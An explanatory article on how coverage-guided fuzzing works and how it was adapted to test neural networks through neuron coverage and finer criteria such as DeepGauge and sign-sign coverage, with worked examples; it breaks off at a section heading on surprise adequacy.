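# Neuron coverage: applying coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks

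## How coverage-guided fuzzing tests a program, and what a neural network changes

Fuzzing tests software by running it on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and watching for the ones that make it fail. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool that generates the inputs, called a fuzzer, also records which parts of the code each input reaches. It then builds new inputs mainly from those that reached new code. Security researchers widely adopted the method after 2013, and from 2017 on other researchers applied it to neural networks. A network has no obvious counterpart to a line of code that has not yet run, so these researchers counted neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates.

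Whether neuron coverage helps find errors depends on how much of coverage-guided fuzzing still applies to neural networks, so this section first explains how the method tests an ordinary program.

### One value in four billion

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced neuron coverage, shows a program that misbehaves only if its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. A 32-bit input can take 2³² values, so a random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the bug. A million random inputs would find it with a probability of roughly 0.02%, and a tester would need about three billion for even odds.

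Three billion tries can be feasible. Michał Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), estimated in his blog post *afl-fuzz* (2014) that one machine can run a fast program billions of times a day. But if the rare value is 64 bits instead of 32, the average wait at a billion tries a day is about 50 million years. Older fuzzers had no way to shorten this wait. In *Binary Coverage the Wrong Way* (2026), the security blogger Charlie describes leaving one running for a week and finding that none of its inputs had passed a check for the same 0xdeadbeef at the start of a packet.

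Running the fuzzer faster only postpones the problem, because the fuzzer can't tell how close an input is to causing a crash. The input 0xdeadbeee is off by one and the input 0 is off by billions, but the program runs without crashing on both.

Now suppose the program checks the number one byte at a time.

```
if byte1 == 0xde:
    if byte2 == 0xad:
        if byte3 == 0xbe:
            if byte4 == 0xef:
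                crash()
```

Only one value out of 4.3 billion still triggers the bug, but an input with the right first byte now runs a line that other inputs do not run. If the fuzzer picks one of the four bytes at random and gives it a random value, it gets the first byte right once in 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average. If it keeps that input and goes on changing copies of it, the second byte takes another 1,024 tries or so, and the whole value takes about 4,096. The waiting times for the four bytes add up, whereas without the intermediate signal the four factors of 256 would multiply. In a 1,000-byte file, where the fuzzer also has to hit the right position, the same sum gives about a million tries, which still takes minutes or hours.

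This all depends on the code exposing partial progress, which ordinary code often doesn't do. A processor can compare all 32 bits in a single instruction, leaving no partial match for the fuzzer to detect. Zalewski thought such "atomic" checks were a hard limit of his tool. Then he ran it on an XML parser for two days, starting from `<a b="c">d</a>`, and it produced a file with a CDATA section, which opens with the nine characters `<![CDATA[`. Random bit flips alone would be very unlikely to produce that string. The saved files showed that the tool had built it up in steps, from `<![` to `<![C`, `<![CD` and `<![CDA`. Zalewski suggested that either the compiler had unrolled a string comparison into separate one-character checks, or the parser's own code already worked that way. In both cases, the parser checks one character at a time, as in the nested version above.

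Later tools produce the effect on purpose. *Compare coverage for AFL++ QEMU* (Fioraldi, 2019) describes laf-intel, a compiler add-on that splits large comparisons into one-byte steps, and adds a method for recording partial matches when the tester has no source code. In a 15-hour run on an image library, the number of saved inputs doubled, but on other programs the technique can change nothing or slow fuzzing down, so Fioraldi left it off by default. A newer technique, which AFL++'s *fuzzing in depth* usually recommends instead, logs the values the program compares against and pastes them into the input at different places. It finds 0xdeadbeef almost at once if the program does not transform its input before comparing.

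### Kinds of code coverage

"Reached something new" needs a definition, and software engineers have several. Each is a coverage criterion, a rule that lists what a test suite (the set of inputs used for checking) must exercise, so that a tester can say what share it has exercised. Here is a function that decides whether a vehicle brakes:

```
def brake(obstacle, moving, override):
    force = 0
    if (obstacle and moving) or override:
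        force = 1
    return force
```

Statement coverage is full when every statement has run. One test with obstacle and moving true and override false achieves this. Branch coverage is full when every decision has gone both ways, so it needs another test in which the `if` condition is false, such as one with all three variables false.

Those two tests would still pass if the programmer had typed `obstacle or moving` by accident, which would make the vehicle brake whenever it moved. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which safety rules often require for aircraft software, is stricter. It requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own while the others stay fixed, and four tests are enough to do that here.

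| obstacle | moving | override | force |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 1 |
| false | true | false | 0 |
| true | false | false | 0 |
| false | true | true | 1 |

The first and second rows differ only in `obstacle`, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of the first and third rows for `moving`, and of the second and fourth rows for `override`. With the typing mistake, the outcome in the second row would be 1, and the test would fail.

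### The AFL loop, step by step

AFL, which Zalewski released in 2013, made coverage guidance routine. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, by Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, calls it the field's de facto standard. AFL++, its volunteer-maintained successor, keeps Zalewski's technical account in its documentation as *Technical Details*. Parts of the account are out of date, but many current fuzzers still use the core mechanism it describes.

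It starts before any testing, when the compiler turns the source code into a runnable program. AFL inserts a few extra instructions at each branch point; this is instrumentation. Every block of code, meaning a stretch without jumps, gets a random number as its identifier. Each time a block runs, the inserted instructions do this:

```
map[here XOR previous] += 1
previous = here shifted right by one bit
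```

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose block A has the identifier 10 (binary 1010) and block B has 6 (0110). When the program goes from A to B, `previous` is 5, and 6 XOR 5 is 3, so counter 3 goes up. When it goes from B to A, `previous` is 3, and 10 XOR 3 is 9, so counter 9 goes up. Without the shift, both directions would increment counter 12, and every block that jumps back to itself would increment counter 0.

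AFL counts edges, the jumps from one block to another, which gives a measure close to branch coverage. Edge counts can also distinguish paths that run the same blocks in a different order. For example, A→B→C→D→E and A→B→D→C→E run the same five blocks but follow a different set of edges. AFL stores the counts in a map, usually called the bitmap, of 65,536 one-byte counters. Two edges sometimes share a counter, and in a program with 10,000 branches about 7% of them do. Zalewski accepted these collisions because a map of that size fits in the processor's cache and the fuzzer can scan it in microseconds.

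After a run, AFL sorts each counter into one of eight buckets. Counts of one, two and three each get their own bucket, and the buckets then widen, starting with four to seven and ending with 128 and above. A loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 stays in the same bucket, but a block that runs twice instead of once moves to a different one, which AFL treats as new behaviour.

The user gives the fuzzer one or more starting inputs, called seeds, to mutate. The seeds begin the corpus, the growing set of inputs that AFL keeps in a queue. For every edge reached so far, AFL looks for the input that reaches it with the best combination of short running time and small file size. From these inputs it builds a favored set that together reaches every known edge, usually a tenth to a fifth of the corpus. While any favored input is still waiting its turn, AFL skips non-favored inputs 99% of the time.

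AFL first mutates the chosen input systematically. It flips single bits, then longer runs of bits, adds and subtracts integers up to 35, and inserts values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest integer the machine can hold. In the next stage, called havoc, it applies between 2 and 128 random changes to the same input, including inserting and overwriting whole blocks. If a full pass through the queue finds nothing new, AFL also splices two inputs together and mutates the result. It makes all these changes without any understanding of the program, and is guided only by its choice of which inputs to keep.

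AFL adds an input to the corpus if its run hits an edge that no earlier run hit, or moves an edge's hit count into a bucket not seen before. It discards all other inputs. For example, after a run that takes the route A→B→C→D→E, a run that takes A→B→C→A→E counts as new because it adds the edges C→A and A→E. After those two runs, a route that loops through A, B and C three times before going on to D and E adds no new edge, though its repeated edges may reach a new bucket. AFL doesn't check whether a whole path is new, because almost every path would be.

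A fuzzer also needs a way to decide whether a run went wrong, which testers call an oracle. AFL's oracle is crude and detects only crashes and hangs. Sanitizers extend it by adding checks to the program under test that report otherwise silent errors, such as an integer overflow or a write outside the allotted memory. To avoid counting the same bug repeatedly, AFL treats a crash as distinct only if its trace contains an edge that no earlier crash had, or lacks one that all earlier crashes shared.

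A program can also return a wrong answer without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses bugs in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Relying on those failures leaves out one class of bugs in conventional programs, but nearly all bugs in neural networks.

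To measure how much the guidance helps, Zalewski ran AFL on GNU patch, a small utility that applies edits to text files. He started each run from a dummy text file and changed only the signal that decided which inputs to keep.

| Signal | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file alone | 156 | 163 |
| None, single round | 182 | 205 |
| None, running about as long as the guided versions | 228 | 265 |
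| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New edges and hit-count buckets (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

That is one program, and the yardstick is coverage, the very thing AFL pursues. Fioraldi and colleagues ran a broader test that counted bugs: 25 programs known to contain some, 23 hours per run, 20 runs each, with one component of AFL swapped out at a time. The rule of keeping anything new came out well. When they replaced it with a rule that kept only inputs raising an overall score, the average result for bugs found fell from 83 to 70 on a scale normalized to 100. (PHP was an exception. There the score-chasing version was the only one to find bugs, without increasing coverage at all.)

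Hit counts did worse than expected. Removing them raised the bug score from 74 to 88, although the version with hit counts did slightly better on a different set of 22 programs, where coverage was the only criterion. Fioraldi and colleagues suspect that the finer signal fills the corpus with inputs that barely differ, on which the fuzzer wastes time. The result varied a lot from program to program, but it suggests that a more sensitive coverage measure does not always guide a fuzzer better.

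### Fuzzing in late 2026

Language models that read code and look for bugs are now a serious competitor to fuzzing. The best direct comparison comes from Google's security team Project Zero. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that search for bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The language-model system, BigSleep, reviews new code once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

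Groß wrote the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, which runs continuously. According to *Using Historical Information for Fuzzing JavaScript Engines*, it builds its test programs in its own intermediate language, which keeps their syntax and meaning valid. If it mutated raw bytes instead, a JavaScript engine would reject nearly all the results as malformed. Fratric (2021), also of Project Zero, had found over 40 vulnerabilities in the browser engine WebKit with a fuzzer that generated test files from a grammar, but reports that coverage-guided mutation gives better results on modern JavaScript engines.

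From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. These figures depend heavily on the counting method. BigSleep led by 441 to 316 in raw bug reports. Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95 in reports labelled as vulnerabilities, but many of those were duplicates or described behaviour that the developers intended. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that had led to at least one fix. The overlap is even less certain, because the bug tracker tends to understate it, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 gave roughly 60%. Either way, each system finds a substantial number of bugs that the other misses, and Groß recommends running both. There is no comparison of cost per bug, because nobody has tuned either system for that.

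Fuzzing is also limited because, however long it runs, it can show that a bug exists but provides little information about inputs it never tried. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs along the way that had gone undetected for years. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the program must do, and nobody has one for "stop if there is a pedestrian in this picture".

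### The parts of a neural network

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs. With weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1, the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 give 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. Swapping the inputs gives a sum of −1.0, which is negative, so the activation is 0. A neuron that outputs zero does not influence the neurons it feeds.

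Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The first layer receives the raw data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and the last gives the answer, such as one score for "car" and another for "face". Image networks often have convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture. The outputs from one set form a channel, which testing tools usually treat as a single neuron by averaging over positions. The weights are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Training adjusts them little by little until the network's answers fit a large collection of examples.

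Training relies on gradients. A gradient lists how much an output changes for a tiny change in each of the numbers it depends on. Training holds the input fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The testing tools instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∂y/∂x, where y is the activation of any chosen neuron and x is the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel and shows which pixels to brighten or darken to increase y.

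For the neuron above, with the inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the gradient is (2, −3), so adding 0.01 to the first input adds 0.02 to the activation. The search can use this gradient to choose which way to change the inputs, whereas AFL has no equivalent to direct its mutations. But if the inputs are swapped, the activation is zero and the gradient is (0, 0). Small changes to the inputs then leave the activation at zero, so the search has no direction to follow, just as AFL has none at the check for 0xdeadbeef.

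An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers were using input gradients to build adversarial examples, and to make pictures of what a network responds to, well before anyone thought to use gradients to raise coverage.

### The same code for every input

Pei and colleagues show a road image for which a self-driving network correctly steers left. Darken the image a little and the network steers right, into the guardrail. As far as the software is concerned, nothing has gone wrong. No memory error occurs, no sanitizer reports anything, and the program does what its programmers wrote. It also runs the same lines of code on both images. Reduced to its essentials, a simple network looks like this:

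```
for weights, bias in layers:
    x = maximum(0, weights @ x + bias)
return x
```

The `@` sign multiplies a table of weights by a list of numbers. No `if` in this code depends on the image, and the loop body runs once per layer whatever the image shows. A single input therefore gives full statement coverage. It also gives full branch coverage, since the loop both continues and ends. MC/DC adds nothing to branch coverage here because the code has no compound conditions.

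Pei and colleagues checked this on fifteen networks, three for each of five kinds of data: handwritten digits, general photographs, road images, PDF files and Android apps. The smallest had 52 neurons and the largest 94,059. Ten randomly picked test inputs gave 100% code coverage on all fifteen, and for most of the networks one input was enough. They measured coverage of lines of Python, but the heavy arithmetic happens in compiled libraries. A fuzzer might detect a little more variation there, though probably not much, because those routines mostly loop over arrays whose size doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

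This makes a coverage-guided fuzzer almost useless. The first seed fills nearly the whole coverage map. After that, a mutation that sends the car into the guardrail produces the same trace as one that changes nothing, so the fuzzer discards both.

The numbers passing through the code do differ between the two images. The `maximum` in the middle line acts like an `if` that checks whether a number is positive, but every neuron shares that line, so line coverage is the same whichever neurons are positive. Pei and colleagues proposed counting each neuron separately and treating it as covered once its output passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, ten inputs that had run every line of code covered at most 34% of the neurons in any of the fifteen networks, and 0.3% in the largest.

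## Neuron coverage and its finer-grained versions

Neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Pei and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network of eight neurons. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so that picture alone gives a coverage of 62.5%.

For a test suite T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, the formula is:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

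Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and the vertical bars mean "the number of elements in". The formula in the DeepXplore paper has ∀ ("for all") where this one has "for at least one". Taken literally, it would count only the neurons that every test activates, so adding a test could lower coverage but never raise it. This is clearly a slip, because the paper's description of its experiments requires only "at least one input". Later definitions, such as the one in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), use "there exists".

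Researchers count neurons because they think each one tends to detect its own feature of the input, so an inactive neuron represents a learned rule that no test has tried. Pei and colleagues checked this on LeNet-5, a network with 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits. A typical image activated about 84 of them. On average, two images shared 74 active neurons if they showed the same digit and 46 if they showed different digits.

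An uncovered neuron is still much less informative than an uncovered line of code. A programmer can read the condition that guards the line and write an input that satisfies it. A neuron has weights but no description, so the tester learns that it hasn't been activated, but not what kind of picture would activate it. There may be no such picture, in which case the neuron resembles unreachable code.

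### Rescaling each layer

Different layers can output numbers of very different sizes, so a threshold of 0.75 might be trivial in one layer and out of reach in another. Where this happens, Pei and colleagues rescale the outputs of each layer, separately for each input, so that they run from 0 to 1:

scaled output = (output − smallest in layer) / (largest in layer − smallest in layer)

Take a layer of four neurons and two test inputs, A and B.

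| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Scaled | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Output on B | 4 | 4.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scaled | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

At a threshold of 0.75, A covers neuron 4 and B covers neurons 1 and 2, so together they cover three of the four neurons, or 75%. With the misprinted "for all", coverage would be zero, because no neuron passes the threshold on both inputs. Without rescaling, coverage would be 100%, because every neuron outputs more than 0.75 on at least one input.

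Neuron 3 outputs 3 on input A, and it is uncovered only because neuron 4 outputs 5. A third input that produced the outputs 0, 0, 0.003 and 0.001 would cover neuron 3, since 0.003 is the largest value in the layer.

Unless all the outputs in a layer are equal, the largest becomes 1, so every input covers at least one neuron in that layer. In a large network, this minimum can make up much of the score. *DeepGauge*, a paper discussed below, counts 94,059 neurons in 176 layers in ResNet-50, the largest network that Pei and colleagues tested. If Pei and colleagues divided it into layers in the same way, a single input covers at least 176 neurons, or 0.19%. Their ten random inputs covered 0.3%.

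Multiplying all of a layer's outputs by the same positive constant doesn't change the rescaled values, because the constant cancels in the fraction. If an image produces outputs a hundred times larger than any training image did, but in the same proportions as an ordinary image, the two images get the same rescaled values. The rescaling therefore discards information a tester might want, since extreme outputs suggest that the input is unlike the training data.

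### Thresholds and saturation

In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 would raise the coverage to 100%, and raising it to 0.99 would lower the coverage to 50%. Coverage in real networks is just as sensitive to the threshold. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through three LeNet networks. At a threshold of 0.75, the coverage was 57.7% for LeNet-1, 76.4% for LeNet-4 and 83.6% for LeNet-5.

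This seems to conflict with results from Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018). In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, they picked 25 random MNIST images for each of ten networks and got almost 100% neuron coverage on all ten without finding any adversarial examples. They concluded that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve to give confidence in a network.

But they counted a neuron as activated if its value was above 0, not 0.75. They also replaced every pixel that was exactly 0, as most of the background in MNIST is, with a random value between 0 and 0.1. This suggests that they counted the 784 input pixels as neurons too. If so, the pixels made up most of the total, since their networks had at most 500 hidden neurons (those between the input and output layers), and the replacement alone covered nearly all the pixels. Their networks also differed from LeNet in having no convolutional layers. So the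 two results don't conflict, and the 25-image experiment is evidence against neuron coverage only at a threshold of 0.

Nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold, so a coverage percentage means little unless the threshold is reported with it. Pei and colleagues used 0 when searching for failures, 0.25 when measuring how varied the resulting images were, and 0.75 when comparing neuron coverage with code coverage.

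A low threshold leads to saturation, where a criterion is so near its maximum that further tests can barely raise it. Saturation can also occur at a high threshold. At 0.75, the full test set of PDF files covered 100% of the neurons in the malware detectors that Pei and colleagues tested. In *DeepTest* (2017), which applied neuron coverage to self-driving networks, 100 road images already covered 97% of one model's neurons. Transforming those images produced 7,000 more, which raised the number of covered neurons from 13,008 to 13,080.

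Saturation can also hide obvious gaps in a test suite. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes an experiment with EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, in which each test suite contained 28,000 images of a single class. All the suites scored equally high on neuron coverage. This is consistent with the finding that two images of different digits activate different neurons, because handwriting varies, and over thousands of images of one digit nearly every neuron passes the threshold at some point.

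A saturated criterion is as useless to a fuzzer as line coverage was, because new inputs can't increase coverage any further. Most of the later criteria are attempts to fix this by adding entries to the coverage map.

### DeepGauge: how strongly, not just whether

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected to both the rescaling and the single threshold. Some neurons have a high average output and hardly vary, while others have a low average and vary a lot. A neuron whose outputs are always small will never pass a fixed threshold, however thorough the tests are. They also found that adding thousands of adversarial examples to the test set barely changed neuron coverage at any of the thresholds they tried (0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75).

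Their alternative judges each neuron against its own range of outputs. They run the whole training set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output, low(n) and high(n). They call the range between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Four criteria follow.

**k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

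KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

**Neuron boundary coverage** counts the corner cases that the tests reach. Each neuron has two, one below low(n) and one above high(n):

NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above their high + neurons pushed below their low) / (2 × |N|)

**Strong neuron activation coverage** keeps only the upper corner:

SNAC(T) = (neurons pushed above their high) / |N|

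**Top-k neuron coverage** doesn't use the training ranges. It counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

TKNC(T, k) = (neurons that were ever in the top k of their layer) / |N|

The four-neuron layer from above can serve again, with k = 3 sections and some invented training ranges.

| Neuron | Training range | Output on A | Output on B | Sections reached |
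|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 9 | 0 | 4 | lowest, middle |
| 2 | 0 to 3.9 | 1 | 4.1 | lowest |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 0 | lowest, middle |
| 4 | 0 to 6 | 5 | 1 | lowest, highest |

The two inputs reach 7 of the 12 sections, so multisection coverage is 58%. Neuron 2 exceeds its training maximum on input B, and every other neuron stays within its training range on both inputs. Strong activation coverage is therefore 1/4, and boundary coverage is 1/8. Neuron 4 has the highest activation in the layer on input A, and neuron 2 has the highest on input B, so top-1 coverage is 2/4. With k = 2, neurons 3 and 1 are also counted, which raises top-k coverage to 4/4.

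Boundary coverage cannot reach 100% here. All four neurons have a training minimum of zero, and a ReLU cannot output anything lower, so the lower corners are unreachable. Ma and colleagues suspected this effect in their results, where boundary coverage was usually lower than strong activation coverage.

As the threshold approaches 1, neuron coverage turns into top-1 coverage, because rescaling gives the most active neuron in each layer the value 1. This is why both measures gave 50% in the example.

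An uncovered item means something different under each of these criteria. An empty section means that no test has produced an activation in that part of the neuron's range. The training data may not have done so either, because the training run records only the two ends of the range. An uncovered upper corner means that no test has pushed the neuron past its training maximum, as expected of a test set that resembles the training data. Covered corners are more informative, since they point to tests that are unusual for the network. A neuron left uncovered by top-k coverage has never been among the k most active in its layer. That may also be normal, since Ma and colleagues found that often only a fixed subset of each layer's neurons ever ranks that high.

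Ma and colleagues tried the criteria on the LeNet networks and on two large networks that classify photographs, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The table gives some of the results for LeNet-4. They used two published methods for making adversarial examples, JSMA and CW, to produce 10,000 images each, which they added to the 10,000 ordinary ones.

| Criterion | Ordinary test images | With JSMA images | With CW images |
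|---|---|---|---|
| Multisection, k = 1,000 | 70.4% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| Multisection, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong activation | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |

None of these is saturated, and all of them rise when the JSMA images are added. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding defects. But adding the images also doubles the number of tests, which by itself raises multisection coverage when there are many sections. A test can reach at most one section per neuron. If a neuron's outputs were spread uniformly at random over its range, 10,000 tests would reach about 63% of 10,000 sections, and 20,000 tests would reach 86%. The experiment has no third test set with 10,000 further ordinary images, which would be needed to separate the effect of the JSMA images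 from the effect of running more tests. For the large networks, Ma and colleagues used 5,000 photographs, which could reach at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections, however varied they were.

Strong activation coverage does better here, because extra tests alone don't raise it. Adding the CW images, which differ very little from the originals, left it at exactly 13.5%. But it depends heavily on the upper limit that a neuron's output must exceed. When Ma and colleagues raised that limit by one standard deviation of the neuron's output, coverage by the ordinary images fell from 13.5% to 0.7%, which is one neuron out of 148.

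In the one-class experiment on EMNIST, boundary coverage was low for all the suites but differed somewhat between them, whereas neuron coverage did not differ.

The finer criteria take more computation and memory. Neuron coverage needs one run of the network per test and one yes-or-no entry per neuron, or about 12 kilobytes for ResNet-50. Multisection coverage first needs a run over the entire training set, which is more than 1.4 million images for the photograph networks. With 10,000 sections per neuron, it then needs 940 million entries for ResNet-50, or about 118 megabytes, compared with 64 kilobytes for AFL's whole map.

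### Sign-sign coverage: one neuron's effect on the next

All the criteria so far measure neurons individually. In ordinary software, MC/DC is stricter than branch coverage because it requires tests to show that each condition independently affects the decision. Sun and colleagues adapted this to neural networks by treating a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions.

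Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, looks at pairs made up of one neuron and one neuron in the next layer. The "sign" of a neuron records whether its sum is negative before the ReLU, with zero counting as positive. Two test inputs together cover a pair if:

- the earlier neuron has a different sign on the two inputs;
- every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign;
- the later neuron has a different sign on the two inputs.

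The definition follows the pattern of the braking function in the previous section, where changing only `obstacle` between two rows of the table changed the outcome. Meeting the definition also roughly implies neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because a neuron can change sign only if it is positive on one of the two inputs.

However, the match with MC/DC is not exact, as an example from Sun and colleagues shows. In it, a neuron computes 2a − 7b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of three earlier neurons.

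| Input | Sums before the ReLU | Outputs a, b, c | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | −14 |

The first neuron goes from positive to negative, the other two keep their signs, and the later neuron goes from positive to negative. By the definition, this covers the pair of the first neuron and the later one. But the first neuron did not cause the later neuron's sign change. If b had stayed at 0, the later neuron would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The rest of the drop, from 0 to −14, comes from the second neuron, whose output rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign.

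This cannot happen in MC/DC, because a condition held fixed stays true or stays false, whereas a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a great deal. Sun and colleagues chose these inputs only to keep the arithmetic simple. Their actual method looks for a second input as close as possible to the first, which should keep such side effects small, although the definition doesn't require closeness. They also propose three companion criteria that accept a large change in value instead of a change in sign, in the earlier layer, the later neuron or both.

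If a pair remains uncovered, no two tests isolate the effect of the first neuron's sign on the second's. This is more specific than knowing that a neuron was never active. However, two ordinary photographs will rarely differ in the sign of just one neuron in a layer of hundreds. A test set of collected photographs will therefore leave most pairs uncovered, so in practice a tester has to construct inputs to cover them.

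Constructing tests is slow because there are far more pairs of neurons than neurons. Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each have 200 neurons but 10,000 pairs. For each pair, Sun and colleagues start from an image and freeze the sign of every neuron in the layers up to the one they are testing. With the signs fixed, that part of the network reduces to linear equations. They then reverse the pair's two signs and use a standard solver to look for the nearest image that fits. One attempt took between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds on their small networks, so 10,000 pairs need well over an hour, and more if the solver fails on the first image and has to try others. Measuring an existing suite's coverage is also slow, because 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs of inputs.

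One shortcut is to consider only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, which gave Sun and colleagues similar results. On VGG-16, a large image-classification network, they treated groups of neurons as single units and sampled 2,000 pairs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) likewise replaces single neurons with feature maps (the output channels of a convolutional layer). *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) excludes sign-sign coverage from its main study because of the computation required and reports only one small experiment with it.

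### Combinations and paths

In an example from Pei and colleagues, a network might handle "nose" and "red" correctly when they appear separately but fail on a clown with a red nose. Neuron coverage can't detect that this combination is untested, because a picture of a face and a picture of a red car are enough to cover the neurons for "nose" and "red". Combination criteria, such as those of the tool DeepCT, therefore require tests that activate different combinations of neurons in the same layer.

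A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, and each pair can be on-on, on-off, off-on or off-off, which makes 19,800 items to cover. Groups of three neurons give about 1.3 million items, and the whole layer at once gives 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. Each uncovered item is a specific combination of on and off states that no test has produced. But many combinations may be impossible. If two neurons respond to nearly the same feature, no input will activate one strongly and leave the other off, and the tester has no easy way to tell an impossible combination from one that the tests have missed.

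Path criteria are the finest-grained. An input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden neurons are on and which are off. Huang, in slides also titled *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, compares this pattern to an execution path, the sequence of branches an input takes through a program. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes "safety coverage", which requires one test for every activation pattern.

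Each additional neuron can double the number of activation patterns. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons, which allow up to 2⁵² patterns, and running one test for each would take over 12,000 years at a billion tests a day. Huang puts the number of patterns in realistic networks at more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Within one pattern the network is a linear function, which a solver can check exactly, so checking every pattern this way would amount to a formal proof about the network. One test per pattern would be weaker evidence than such a proof.

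Ma and colleagues also propose a coarser version that records only the k most active neurons in each layer and counts how many different patterns the tests produce. On LeNet-1 with k = 1, the 10,000 test images produced 76 patterns. On VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, so on these larger networks the criterion does little more than count the images. Coverage gives a fuzzer no guidance when it leads the fuzzer to keep nearly every input, which is why AFL avoids recording whole paths.

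Other measures, such as surprise coverage and Neural Coverage, avoid listing combinations by summarizing the activations of a whole layer.

### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

Most of this work dates from when testing tools dealt mainly with image classifiers. Language models today are mostly transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them together. A transformer layer has an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which applies the same weights to each token separately. The units inside the feed-forward step are neurons in the usual sense.

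Such a neuron outputs one number for every token. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens it has 1,000 activations, so it isn't clear what "its output exceeds the threshold" means. The usual solution is to average the activations over the tokens, as tools for image networks average a channel over all positions in the picture. All the formulas above then apply unchanged.

Averaging hides short, strong responses. Suppose one neuron outputs 9 on a single token of a 100-token prompt and 0 on the rest, while another outputs 0.3 on every token. Their averages are 0.09 and 0.3, so at a threshold of 0.2 only the second neuron counts as covered, although the first neuron's peak output was thirty times as high. A neuron that responds to one rare word or symbol behaves like the first one, and a tester would presumably want to know whether the tests had ever activated it.

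The result also depends on prompt length. If the same token appears in a prompt of 10 tokens instead of 100, the first neuron averages 0.9 and becomes covered. A tester could therefore raise coverage by shortening the prompts, without testing anything new.

Many transformers use smoother functions than the ReLU, and these can output negative numbers. Positive and negative values then partly cancel in the average. For example, an output of 1 on one token and −0.1 on twenty others averages slightly below zero, so even a threshold of 0 would miss the response.

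For the combination criteria, averaging also removes information about when each neuron was active. Two neurons that respond at opposite ends of a long document appear to be active together, even though they are never active on the same token.

Taking the maximum over tokens instead of the average would preserve the peaks. But a longer prompt gives every neuron more chances to pass the threshold, so coverage would rise with prompt length and saturate sooner.

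## Measures based on the spread of activations

Threshold criteria record that an activation passed a limit, but not by how much. If a neuron's highest output in training was 9, outputs of 9.1 and 900 count the same. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), several later criteria treat activations as continuous numbers instead. Surprise adequacy measures how far one input's activations lie from those of the training data. Neural Coverage measures how widely activations vary over a whole test suite, and it has led to a dispute about what a measure must do to count as coverage.

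### Surprise adequacy and surprise coverage

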